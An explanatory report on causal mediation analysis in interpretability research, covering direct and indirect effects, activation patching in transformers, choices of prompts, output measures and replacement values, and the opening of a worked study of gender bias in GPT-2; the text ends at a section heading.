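# Causal mediation analysis for finding which parts of a neural network carry a concept

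## Direct and indirect effects, and the network as a causal graph

Causal mediation analysis is a family of methods for splitting the effect of a cause into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Statisticians, epidemiologists and social scientists developed it for studies of people. It can estimate, for example, how much of a gender gap in hiring arises through differences in job qualifications. Since about 2020, interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks produce their outputs, have applied it to the inside of language models. They treat a layer or a single neuron as the mediator and test whether a concept in the input, such as grammatical number or a person's gender, affects the output through it.

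### The drug and the aspirin

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) illustrates the distinction with a drug that treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin.

Which effect matters depends on the decision. A health service needs the total effect if it wants to know whether the drug helps patients who keep taking aspirin as they do now. A manufacturer that has found a way to remove the headache needs the direct effect, to know whether the drug will still work when patients no longer take the extra aspirin. The indirect effect is the effect of the extra aspirin alone. Measuring it would require withholding the drug from each patient but giving them as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug.

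Direct and indirect effects compare outcomes under interventions, which are written with the do-operation. The expression do(X = x) means that an experimenter sets X to x, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and lets the rest of the system respond. This differs from observing that X equals x. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives the example of an educational programme and the homework its students do. If enrolment is voluntary, students who already like studying may enrol more often, so comparing enrolled with unenrolled students mixes the programme's effect with that of motivation. Random assignment stops motivation from influencing enrolment, as the do-operation does.

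Let X be the treatment, with values 0 (absent) and 1 (present), M the mediator and Y the outcome. M(x) is the value that the mediator takes after do(X = x), and Y(x, m) is the outcome after do(X = x) and do(M = m). For a single patient, Pearl's three quantities are:

$$\text{total effect} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

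The population value of each effect is its average over the patients. "Natural" means that the mediator takes whatever level it would have reached in each individual on its own. A controlled direct effect instead fixes the mediator at one level for everyone, so it can differ from the natural direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. If aspirin is fixed at a normal dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the patient recovers when treated. The drug and the aspirin work only in combination, which statisticians call an interaction.

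The definition of the direct effect is older than Pearl's paper. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, called it the "pure direct effect", and according to Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Pearl adopted the definition and changed the name. Robins and Greenland also showed that randomising the treatment is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each subject receives both conditions in turn. By Pearl's account, researchers then did not pursue natural effects for nine years. Indirect effects posed a further conceptual difficulty, because holding the mediator fixed isolates the direct route, but the direct route contains no variable to hold fixed to isolate the indirect one. Pearl got around this by leaving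 the treatment off and changing only the mediator.

### The transformer as a causal graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for every token that could come next. It turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each vector and adds it to that vector. The resulting running sum at each token's position is called the residual stream.

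A layer usually contains two blocks. The attention block has several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every token it can draw on, gathers information from those tokens' streams in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the width of the stream. The activation of any of these parts is the value it takes on a given input, and a neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research relies, has 12 layers of 12 heads, for a total of 144. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers of 25 heads, for a total of 1,200.

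The network's computation graph has a node for each of these quantities and an arrow wherever one enters into the calculation of another. It can serve directly as a causal graph, and it omits nothing because it is the procedure that generates the output. A causal graph in epidemiology, by contrast, is a hypothesis and may omit an unmeasured common cause. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that any intermediate unit, whether a neuron, a head, a whole layer or some group of these, can be a node in the computation graph and therefore a mediator.

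*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as three equations, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). Only X comes from outside, and each other quantity is a fixed function of the one before it. The do-operation then has an exact meaning. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines an intervention on a variable as replacing its function with a constant. Setting a neuron to zero and overwriting it with its value from a different input are both interventions of this kind. The network then recomputes everything downstream as usual.

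In that three-equation chain, all influence of X on Y passes through H₁, so the indirect effect through the whole of H₁ equals the total effect and there is no direct effect. In a transformer, however, the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past the component being tested, and if that component is an attention head, information can also pass through the other heads in its layer, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Every head is therefore like the aspirin, on one route among several. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) drew this comparison in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, when they applied the method to gender bias in language models. The input influences the neuron, which in turn affects the output.

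Having the complete causal graph of a network is not enough to understand it. Geiger and colleagues point out that, in an obvious sense, we already know the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, since its behaviour follows from its weights and activation functions, but these facts give people no grasp of the principles at work. Their own theory, causal abstraction, concerns when a simpler description counts as faithful to the detailed one. Mediation analysis helps by identifying, among a very large number of nodes, those through which a particular change in the input affects the output.

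### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network has one input x, a mediator M = 3x, a bypass B = x that stands in for the residual stream, and an output Y = 2M + B. When the input changes from 0 to 1, we can compute every quantity defined so far from two ordinary runs and two mixed runs.

| Input x | Value of B | Value of M | Output Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, as computed | 0 |
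| 1 | 1 | 3, as computed | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, copied from the run with x = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 3, copied from the run with x = 1 | 6 |

Changing the input from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 7 − 0 = 7. The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but the mediator M keeps its old value, which is 1 − 0 = 1. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays at 0 but M takes the value it would have had at 1. This is 6 − 0 = 6, so the mediator transmits six sevenths of the total effect.

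The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because the toy network is linear. Suppose a one-unit change in the treatment changes the mediator by α and directly changes the outcome by β, and a one-unit change in the mediator changes the outcome by γ. Pearl shows that in the linear case, the direct effect per unit of treatment is β, the indirect effect is αγ and the total is β + αγ. The toy network has α = 3, γ = 2 and β = 1. Real networks are not linear, so their direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total when both are measured from the same starting input.

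Pearl proved in 2001 that the total effect always equals the indirect effect of changing x from 0 to 1 minus the direct effect of changing x back from 1 to 0. In the toy network, changing x back while keeping M at 3 takes Y from 7 to 6, so the direct effect is −1 and the total effect is 6 − (−1) = 7. The two effects always combine this way if one starts from x = 0 and the other from x = 1.

### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

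The last two rows of the table describe states that no input can produce. Whenever x is 0, M is also 0, so M = 3 with B = 0 occurs only if someone sets it. In medicine, such mixed states have caused decades of dispute. Finding out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment requires treating that patient, who is then no longer untreated.

Robins and Richardson, following a 1992 suggestion by Robins and Greenland, describe an experiment that would show the outcome under treatment 1 with the mediator at the value it takes under treatment 0. The experimenter sets the treatment to 0, records the mediator, and returns the subject to their original state. The experimenter then sets the treatment to 1, forces the mediator to the recorded value, and observes the outcome. Robins and Richardson add that returning the subject to their original state is usually impossible in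 the real world, for instance when the outcome is death.

Epidemiologists therefore use assumptions in place of the missing experiment. *Mediation misgivings* (Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose, 2014) lists four. There must be no uncontrolled common causes of exposure and outcome, of mediator and outcome, or of exposure and mediator, and the exposure must not affect anything that confounds the mediator with the outcome. The fourth requires that the mediator's value in one hypothetical world be independent of the outcome in another, which no data could test. Robins and Richardson show why this matters by comparing causal models that make the same predictions for every experiment one could perform on a treatment, a mediator and an outcome. Under Pearl's model the data determine the pure direct effect exactly, while under a weaker model they give only upper and lower bounds.

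Naimi and colleagues argue that their field should replace natural effects with controlled ones. One of their examples is hormone replacement therapy. Women who take it are under closer medical supervision and have more mammograms, which detect more breast cancer. A natural indirect effect would describe women who are off the therapy but receive the screening they would have had on it. No clinic could carry out such a policy, because nobody knows what that screening would have been.

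With a neural network, researchers can run the otherwise impossible experiment in a few lines of code. They run the network on x = 0 and store M, then run it on x = 1 and overwrite M with the stored value. The weights do not change between runs, so the earlier state can be reproduced exactly. Vig and colleagues observe that the "fundamental problem of causal inference", the impossibility of seeing one unit under two different treatments, does not arise, because the same sentence can go through the model under any intervention. The objection that Naimi and colleagues raise is also much weaker here, since it depends on no such intervention existing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes that a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation and the output, so there is no noise to average away within a run. The choice of inputs still introduces chance, so a researcher can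 know the indirect effect exactly for one pair of sentences and be unsure whether it holds for the next.

### Information that is present and information that is used

An older way to look for a concept inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations. If a probe can tell singular subjects from plural ones using the activations at layer 5, then layer 5 contains information about grammatical number, but this doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

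We can add a node to the toy network, C = x, that does not affect the output. Probes trained on M, B and C all recover the input perfectly, so probing does not distinguish the three nodes. Their indirect effects, however, are 6 for M, 1 for B and 0 for C. The effect for C is 0 because nothing downstream depends on it, so overwriting it does not change the output.

Probes can mislead in more ways on real networks. Vig and colleagues mention that a representation may hold information by coincidence, and that it is hard to separate what the probe learned in training from what the network had already learned. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) adds confounding, with refusal as its example. Suppose that the activations at some layer predict very accurately whether a model will refuse a request. Earlier layers might encode another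 concept that shapes both these activations and the refusal, in which case the layer would predict refusals without contributing to them. The probe's accuracy supports only the claim that refusal can be decoded from this layer. If replacing the layer's activations changes the refusal rate, that supports the causal claim that intervening here alters refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the layer is the only mechanism of refusal, or guarantee that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

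Published claims sometimes exceed these limits. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They coded verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal, but grant that many writers may use them only by convention, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

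### Names and signs

Authors use "natural indirect effect" for two quantities. In Pearl's definition, the input stays at its reference value, 0, while the mediator changes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who holds the input at 1 and calls Pearl's quantity the "pure indirect effect". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* classes both as natural and labels them "pure" and "total". Some authors, as Pearl notes, define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the natural direct effect. By the formulas above, that difference is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), which is VanderWeele's version. Pearl objects that an indirect effect obtained by subtraction is redundant and does not represent the same direction of change as the total and direct effects.

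Both versions equal 6 in the toy network, but in language models they can differ enough to change which components look important, so readers need to know which version a paper reports.

The sign convention for the indirect effect also varies, sometimes within one paper. Mueller and colleagues' equation subtracts the output after the intervention from the original output, but the caption of their illustration does the reverse. Vig and colleagues divide the altered output by the original and subtract 1.

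In the rest of this report, effects are defined using a pair of prompts. The clean prompt shows the behaviour under study, and the counterfactual prompt differs from it in the concept. Every effect is the output with the clean value minus the output with the counterfactual value, so a positive number means that the clean value pushes the output towards the clean behaviour. The total effect measures the result of swapping the whole prompt. The direct effect measures the result of swapping the prompt while the mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect measures the result of swapping only the mediator's value, and it has two versions because the rest of the network can run on either prompt.

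| The rest of the network runs on | Difference | Name from here on | Name elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| the clean prompt | Y(clean, M(clean)) − Y(clean, M(counterfactual)) | indirect effect, measured by noising | "natural indirect effect" in Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
| the counterfactual prompt | Y(counterfactual, M(clean)) − Y(counterfactual, M(counterfactual)) | pure indirect effect, measured by denoising | "natural indirect effect" in Pearl, if the counterfactual prompt is the reference |

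The condition in the last cell matters because either prompt in a pair can serve as the reference. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl's definition and use the original, stereotyped sentence as their reference. That sentence is also the one that shows the bias, so their "natural indirect effect" belongs in the first row, with the direction of the comparison reversed.

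## Setting up the test: prompts, output measure and replacement values

Before measuring these effects, a researcher has to choose a pair of prompts, a number that summarises the output, and a value to replace the mediator's own. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) reran several published analyses with different prompts and output measures, and sometimes found that different components stood out.

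### Prompt pairs that differ only in the concept

To test for grammatical number, Mueller and colleagues pair the clean prompt "The key" with the counterfactual prompt "The keys". The first should be followed by "is" and the second by "are", so a simple output measure is the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". If replacing a component's activation changes this measure, the component must respond to some difference between "key" and "keys". One pair can't show whether that difference is number in general or something specific to these two words, so researchers average over many nouns.

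A pair of prompts is unsuitable if another cue changes along with the concept being tested. In "This key" and "These keys", for example, both the first word and the noun mark number. An attention head that passes information from "this" or "these" to the prediction would have an indirect effect even if nothing in the network used the number of the noun.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on three-token patterns that follow either an ABA or an ABB rule. The network sees one complete example and the first two tokens of a new one, and has to supply the third. To find the components that carry the rule, Li and Webb patched between prompts with different rules. Changing the rule usually changes the last token of the example as well, so they also swapped which token came first. For example, if the tokens were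 words, "cat dog dog" follows ABB and "dog cat dog" follows ABA, but both end in "dog", so an effect at that last "dog" cannot come from the token's identity. They also found an effect at the end of the whole sequence, but the input token there differed between the prompts, so they did not treat it as clear evidence of the rule.

The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions. If "keys" took up two tokens and "key" only one, every later word would shift by one place, and a patch would put one word's activation where another's belongs. Zhang and Nanda avoid this by swapping words for similar ones of equal token length, which they call symmetric token replacement. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the quality of responses, patches prompts of unequal length by copying activations only up to the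 length of the shorter prompt. This lets the code run but does not match up the words of two responses that diverge early on.

The choice of counterfactual prompt determines which parts of the model the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark and recall its location. Using activations from an Italian translation instead locates the parts that represent the language of the prompt. The experiment can't detect a component whose activations are the same on both prompts, however much the answer depends on it. For this reason, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses two kinds of counterfactual, one that changes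 the letter of the correct answer and one that changes its content.

Even within one sentence, the choice of which word to change affects the result. In the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the attention heads involved, including three "name mover" heads that copy a name into the prediction. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", they found at most one of the three by patching. When they instead changed the first "John" and the "Mary", they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

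Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a network and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished explanation. Methods being compared must use the same counterfactuals, so the organisers of the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixed one for each input.

### Two contrasts for two roles

Two well-chosen contrasts can separate roles that a single contrast would mix. Li and Webb's second task lists two people with one attribute each and then repeats one of the names, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct answer is "tall". They hypothesized that the network attaches a shared label to each name and its attribute, in effect "pair 1" or "pair 2". To answer, it would first retrieve the repeated name's label and then the attribute token with that label.

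They ran the network on a source prompt, stored each head's output at the repeated name, and patched it into the network's run on one of two receiving prompts.

| Prompt | Correct answer | Answer if the patched head carries the label | Answer if it carries the attribute token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: Alice friendly Bob tall Alice | friendly | – | – |
| Receiving, pairs in reverse order: Bob tall Alice friendly Alice | friendly | tall | friendly |
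| Receiving, attributes exchanged: Alice tall Bob friendly Alice | tall | tall | friendly |

In the source prompt, Alice belongs to pair 1. If a head's output carries "pair 1", inserting it into the run on the prompt with the pairs reversed makes the network retrieve Bob's attribute and answer "tall". Inserting the output of a head that carries the attribute token has no effect there, because the token is "friendly" in both prompts. If the attributes are exchanged instead, the head that carries the token affects the answer and the head that carries "pair 1" does not, because Alice is in pair 1 in both prompts.

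Li and Webb scored each head by how far the patch moved the logit difference towards the expected new answer. The effect for the label was concentrated in heads 3 and 6 of layer 0, the first layer. The effect for the token was spread over layers 2 to 6 and peaked at head 7 of layer 5. The network was the size of GPT-2 small and learned only this task, so a general language model may do the same work in different places.

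The reversed pairs also show why a total effect can be a poor guide to which parts of a network to examine. Swapping the whole prompt changes both the label and the position of the attribute, but the two changes cancel and the correct answer is still "friendly". The total effect is therefore close to zero in a network that solves the task. Patching the label alone prevents this cancellation.

Jung, Jang and Chung (2026), in *Who Says What*, applied this approach to models that process video with sound. In their test videos, an animal in each corner of the screen says the name of a country. If the tiger says "Japan", the model should complete "Japan is said by the" with "tiger". The proposed mechanism converts "Japan" into its place in the speaking order, converts that place into a position on the screen, and then retrieves the animal there.

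To test each step, Jung and colleagues made three altered versions of a video. One exchanges the speaking order of two utterances, one exchanges the positions of two animals, and one puts in an animal that was not there before. They patched activations from the altered run into the original run and computed a causal mediation score:

$$s = \big[\ell_{\text{patched}}(y^*) - \ell_{\text{patched}}(y)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{original}}(y^*) - \ell_{\text{original}}(y)\big]$$

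Here ℓ is a logit, y is the original answer, and y\* is the answer expected if the patched activation carries the altered property. Suppose "tiger" has a logit of 12 and "monkey" 9 in the original run, and a patch changes them to 10 and 11. The score for "monkey" is then (11 − 10) − (9 − 12) = 4.

At the word "Japan", exchanging the speaking order had the largest effect, in the middle to late layers. At the last word of the prompt, exchanging the positions had the largest effect in the late layers, and the new animal had the largest effect in the deepest ones. This fits the proposed order of steps, but the exact layers are less certain because Jung and colleagues patched a quarter of the network's depth at a time. They also gave the models the other three speakers in the prompt and kept only correct answers, since the models did poorly otherwise. The result therefore describes how the models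 match speakers to words when they succeed.

### Choosing the output measure

A language model's raw score for a token is called a logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each by their sum. The sum cancels when one probability is divided by another, so

$$\log \frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})} = \text{logit}(\text{is}) - \text{logit}(\text{are})$$

The logit difference is therefore the logarithm of the probability ratio, so the two always rank the runs of a single prompt in the same order, but they differ greatly in scale. Suppose "is" and "are" share all the probability and some component adds 2 to the logit of "is". The table shows the result for three starting points.

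| Logit difference | Change in probability of "is" | Change in log probability of "is" | Change in probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| from −6 to −4 | +1.6 percentage points | +1.98 | +0.016 |
| from −1 to 1 | +46 percentage points | +1.00 | +2.4 |
| from 4 to 6 | +1.6 percentage points | +0.02 | +349 |

The component does the same thing in every row, but only the logit difference changes by the same amount each time. Probability barely changes when the answer is already very likely or very unlikely. Log probability has this problem only when the answer is already likely. The probability ratio exaggerates the effect in that case, so an average over many prompts can depend on the few where the network was most confident. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of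 that sum.

Probability can also miss heads that make the correct answer less likely, as Zhang and Nanda found in the task with John and Mary. GPT-2 small has two such heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head). Patching their clean activations into the counterfactual run should lower the probability of "Mary", but that probability was already only 0.03, so it could fall by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant below about −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it was not detected. When the counterfactual prompt used three unrelated names, the starting probability of "Mary" was only 0.0005, and neither head was detected using probability, though both were still detected using the logit difference.

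The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise the logits of both answers equally, such as a head that promotes verbs in general. That head would increase the log probability of "is". Leaving it out is an advantage for some questions, but a researcher studying how the network decides on a verb at all needs a measure that includes it.

The main weakness of the logit difference is that a patch can improve it by damaging the network. In the counterfactual run, "are" has a high logit and "is" a low one. A patch that scrambles the computation tends to bring the two logits closer together, so the logit difference rises towards zero as if the patch had restored some of the clean behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this by reporting the log probabilities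 of both answers beside the logit difference. *Test, then Route* (2026), which counts how often a patch flips the answer, accepts a flip only if the two candidate answers still account for at least 30% of the probability.

Counting flips or correct answers can misrepresent small contributions. If ten components each contribute a little, patching one may never change the top answer, or one may seem solely responsible because patching it happened to be enough to change the answer. Such measures are better for checking a finished explanation than for finding one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence instead compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run, so it includes every deviation, even those unrelated to the concept.

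Many tasks have more than two possible answers, or answers longer than one token, and recent studies have adapted the measures:

- For subject–verb agreement and for numerical comparisons, where several continuations are acceptable, *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses sets of tokens. In the numerical task it adds up the probability of every correct number and subtracts that of every incorrect one.
- *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies ten levels of stated confidence, and takes the logit of the original level minus the average logit of the other nine.
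- *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) deals with numbers that span several tokens. It adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and compares the totals.

Researchers usually divide the patch's effect by the total effect, so that 0 means no change and 1 means the patch accounts for the whole difference between the prompts. These fractions become unstable when the total effect is small. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports that no example had a gap between the prompts below one millionth. That rules out division by zero, but dividing by a gap of 0.01 would still turn a trivial change into a large fraction.

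### The runs of a patching experiment

Once the prompts and the measure are chosen, the experiment is short. Here is how it works for one attention head and the prompts "The key" and "The keys".

1. Run the network on the clean prompt, "The key", and store the head's activation and the output.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt, "The keys", and store the same two things.
3. For denoising, run "The keys" again, but overwrite the head's activation with the one from "The key". Let every later part of the network recompute, and record the output.
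4. For noising, run "The key" again with the head's activation from "The keys".
5. Repeat for each candidate component and each pair of prompts, and average the effects.

Many studies use only one direction, so they skip step 3 or step 4. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in one direction takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts, plus the two ordinary runs.

Suppose the runs give these invented values:

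| Run | Logit("is") − logit("are") |
|---|---|
| Clean | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual | −2.0 |
| Counterfactual, with the head's clean activation (denoising) | −0.5 |
| Clean, with the head's counterfactual activation (noising) | 2.5 |

The total effect is 3.0 − (−2.0) = 5.0. Denoising gives a pure indirect effect of −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, or 30% of the total. Noising gives an indirect effect of 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5, or 10%. The two indirect effects differ because components can depend on one another.

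Heimersheim and Nanda interpret denoising as testing whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as testing whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. A successful denoising patch gives little evidence of which components compute the answer, because the clean activation of a late component already contains the results of every earlier component that fed into it. Restoring that activation can bring back the clean answer even if the earlier components did most of the computation.

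### What to put in the mediator's place

So far the replacement value has come from a paired prompt. It could also come from a random prompt, an average over many prompts, a constant such as zero, or from adding random noise. Mueller and colleagues describe a trade-off in which paired values are precise but miss many of the components that a task needs, while values that do not depend on the input catch more components, including irrelevant ones.

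A paired replacement value can miss a component that has the same value for both prompts, even if the output depends on it. Suppose the toy network from the previous section has an extra term K, which is 4 for every input, so that its output is Y = 2M + B + K. A paired patch replaces 4 with 4, so the output doesn't change, but setting K to zero lowers the output by 4. In a language model, K might be a head that locates the subject of the sentence, which it does the same way for "key" and "keys". Agreement would fail without this head, yet a paired patch would show no effect.

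Zero ablation would reveal such a head, but it would also pick out a neuron that detects the word "dog". Removing this neuron may lower the probability of "is" relative to "are" in a sentence about a dog. Mueller and colleagues point out that the neuron matters only for that word and doesn't show how the network handles agreement in general. Comparing a pair of prompts such as "The dog" and "The dogs" would exclude the neuron if it responds equally to both forms.

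Zero also has no special meaning for most components. A neuron whose activation normally stays near 5 would be in a highly unusual state at 0. The average activation is a more principled choice for removing information, but it depends on which prompts are used to compute it. If K is 4 on every prompt of the task, its average over the task is also 4, so mean ablation changes nothing and misses K, just as the paired patch did. An average over general text could differ from 4 and reveal K. Resampling ablation uses the activation from one random prompt, which is a value the network has produced, but a single draw can be unrepresentative.

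Averages over a class of inputs are a middle option between paired and constant values. Li and Webb used them to confirm that their networks represented the ABA and ABB rules. At the last token of the example, they subtracted the average activation for one rule and added the average for the other, in every layer at once. This keeps the part of the activation that is specific to the prompt's tokens. In networks trained on at least 100,000 different examples, the prediction switched to the other rule's answer every time. Computing the averages requires labelled examples, and the averages will also reflect anything else that differs between the two classes.

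Adding noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, needs no second prompt, and researchers first used it to trace where language models recall facts. The right amount of noise is hard to choose. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, slightly less noise than the original work used can leave the model able to give the correct answer. Strong noise may do more than remove information, as Zhang and Nanda found for the name mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the counterfactual prompt swapped one name for another, the heads kept the same pattern with the names' roles swapped. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference with swapped names, but only about half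 of it with noise.

Zhang and Nanda recommend exchanging words wherever possible and using noise only where no aligned substitute exists. This is sound advice for locating a concept. To find everything a task depends on, a researcher also needs to use constant replacement values and then check what each component responds to.

### Activations the network never produces

A possible flaw in all these replacements is that they may put the network into states that no input could cause. To some extent the method is meant to do this, as in the toy network's mixed runs. Some questions need an even less natural state. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) consider one head that feeds into another. Patching one head at a time generally cannot show whether the later head would have the same effect if the earlier one changed, so they set both.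 In the task with John and Mary, changing the earlier head altered a name mover's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its usual size. They treat this result as exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

The objection is more serious when the inserted activation is unlike anything the network produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens when a patch replaces only some coordinates of a vector. If the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of a point at the right edge with the second coordinate of a point at the top edge gives a point √2 · r from the centre, outside the disc. Some combination falls outside the natural activations for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. Replacing a head's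 whole output with its value from another prompt avoids this problem, because the network did produce that vector, though alongside different activations.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three interventions move activations from natural ones in practice: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder (a separate model that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions), and patching a learned subspace. In all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other.

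Such a departure can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the departure v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. It can also mislead, as a small network of theirs shows. The network takes a four-number activation h and computes three units, each set to zero if the sum is negative:

- u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- u₂ = h₂ − 0.5
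- u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

If the units add up to more than zero, the network assigns the input to class A. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u₁ and u₂ respectively. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network outputs class A. Only u₃ is active in this case, and no natural input of either class activates it. A researcher who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the patch worked through the network's natural route to A.

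Grant and colleagues then move the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are now silent and the switch to A disappears. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the switch. However, this point is also the average of the two A activations, so an average can also be a state that the network never produces, and this network does not classify even the average of class A as A.

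The damage may appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the example adds an input that represents context. The patched network outputs A, as intended, when this input is low, but between 0.75 and 1 it outputs a third class, C, which no natural activation would produce at those context values. Testing the patch only at low context values would miss the problem.

To keep patched activations close to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to methods that learn which subspace to patch. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the intended combination of concept values to get a target. The penalty grows as the patched activation moves away from this target in distance or direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the intervention's success rate. On artificial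 data, training with a version of the penalty alone gave an average departure of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual training, and success stayed above 99%. The subspaces it found also worked better on classes left out of training.

The version of the penalty that targets individual concepts has worked only in simple artificial settings, and a smaller departure from natural activations can still activate a unit like u₃. The penalty also requires an intervention with trainable parameters, and ordinary patching of a head or neuron has none. For any causal intervention, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the patched activations are from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts.

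## A complete run: gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues first applied mediation analysis to language models in 2020, in a study of stereotypes about occupations. They described it in the long article already mentioned and in a shorter conference paper, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. Researchers had already tried switching individual neurons on and off, but Mueller and colleagues credit the 2020 study with making causal methods popular in interpretability, because it offered a way to score the causal importance of every neuron and attention head.

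### From one prompt to a total effect

The clean prompt is "The nurse said that", which GPT-2 is more likely to continue with "she" than with "he". The output measure is a ratio of two probabilities:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical pronoun})}{p(\text{stereotypical pronoun})}$$

For "nurse", this is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". A value below 1 means the prediction is stereotyped, and an unbiased model would have a value of 1. The counterfactual prompt replaces "nurse" with "man". For a stereotypically male job such as "doctor", the ratio is the probability of "she" divided by that of "he", and the replacement is "woman".

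| Prompt | p(he) | p(she) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 0.32 | 0.02 | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in y:

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

The conference paper prints rounded probabilities, so dividing 0.32 by 0.02 gives 16 instead of 13.1. The longer article reports 31.5% and 2.4%, which give 13.1. The article's figures give a total effect of about 93.8 when intermediate results aren't rounded. The same swap changes the logit difference by about 4.6.

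The total effect can be large even when the bias is small. Suppose a model had no stereotype about nurses, so that y was 1 for the first prompt. It should still give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "The man said that", and if y were 13.1 for that prompt, the total effect would be 12.1. The total effect reflects both the stereotype attached to "nurse" and the ordinary meaning of "man", and patching between the two prompts can pick out components that carry either.

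### The data and the two interventions

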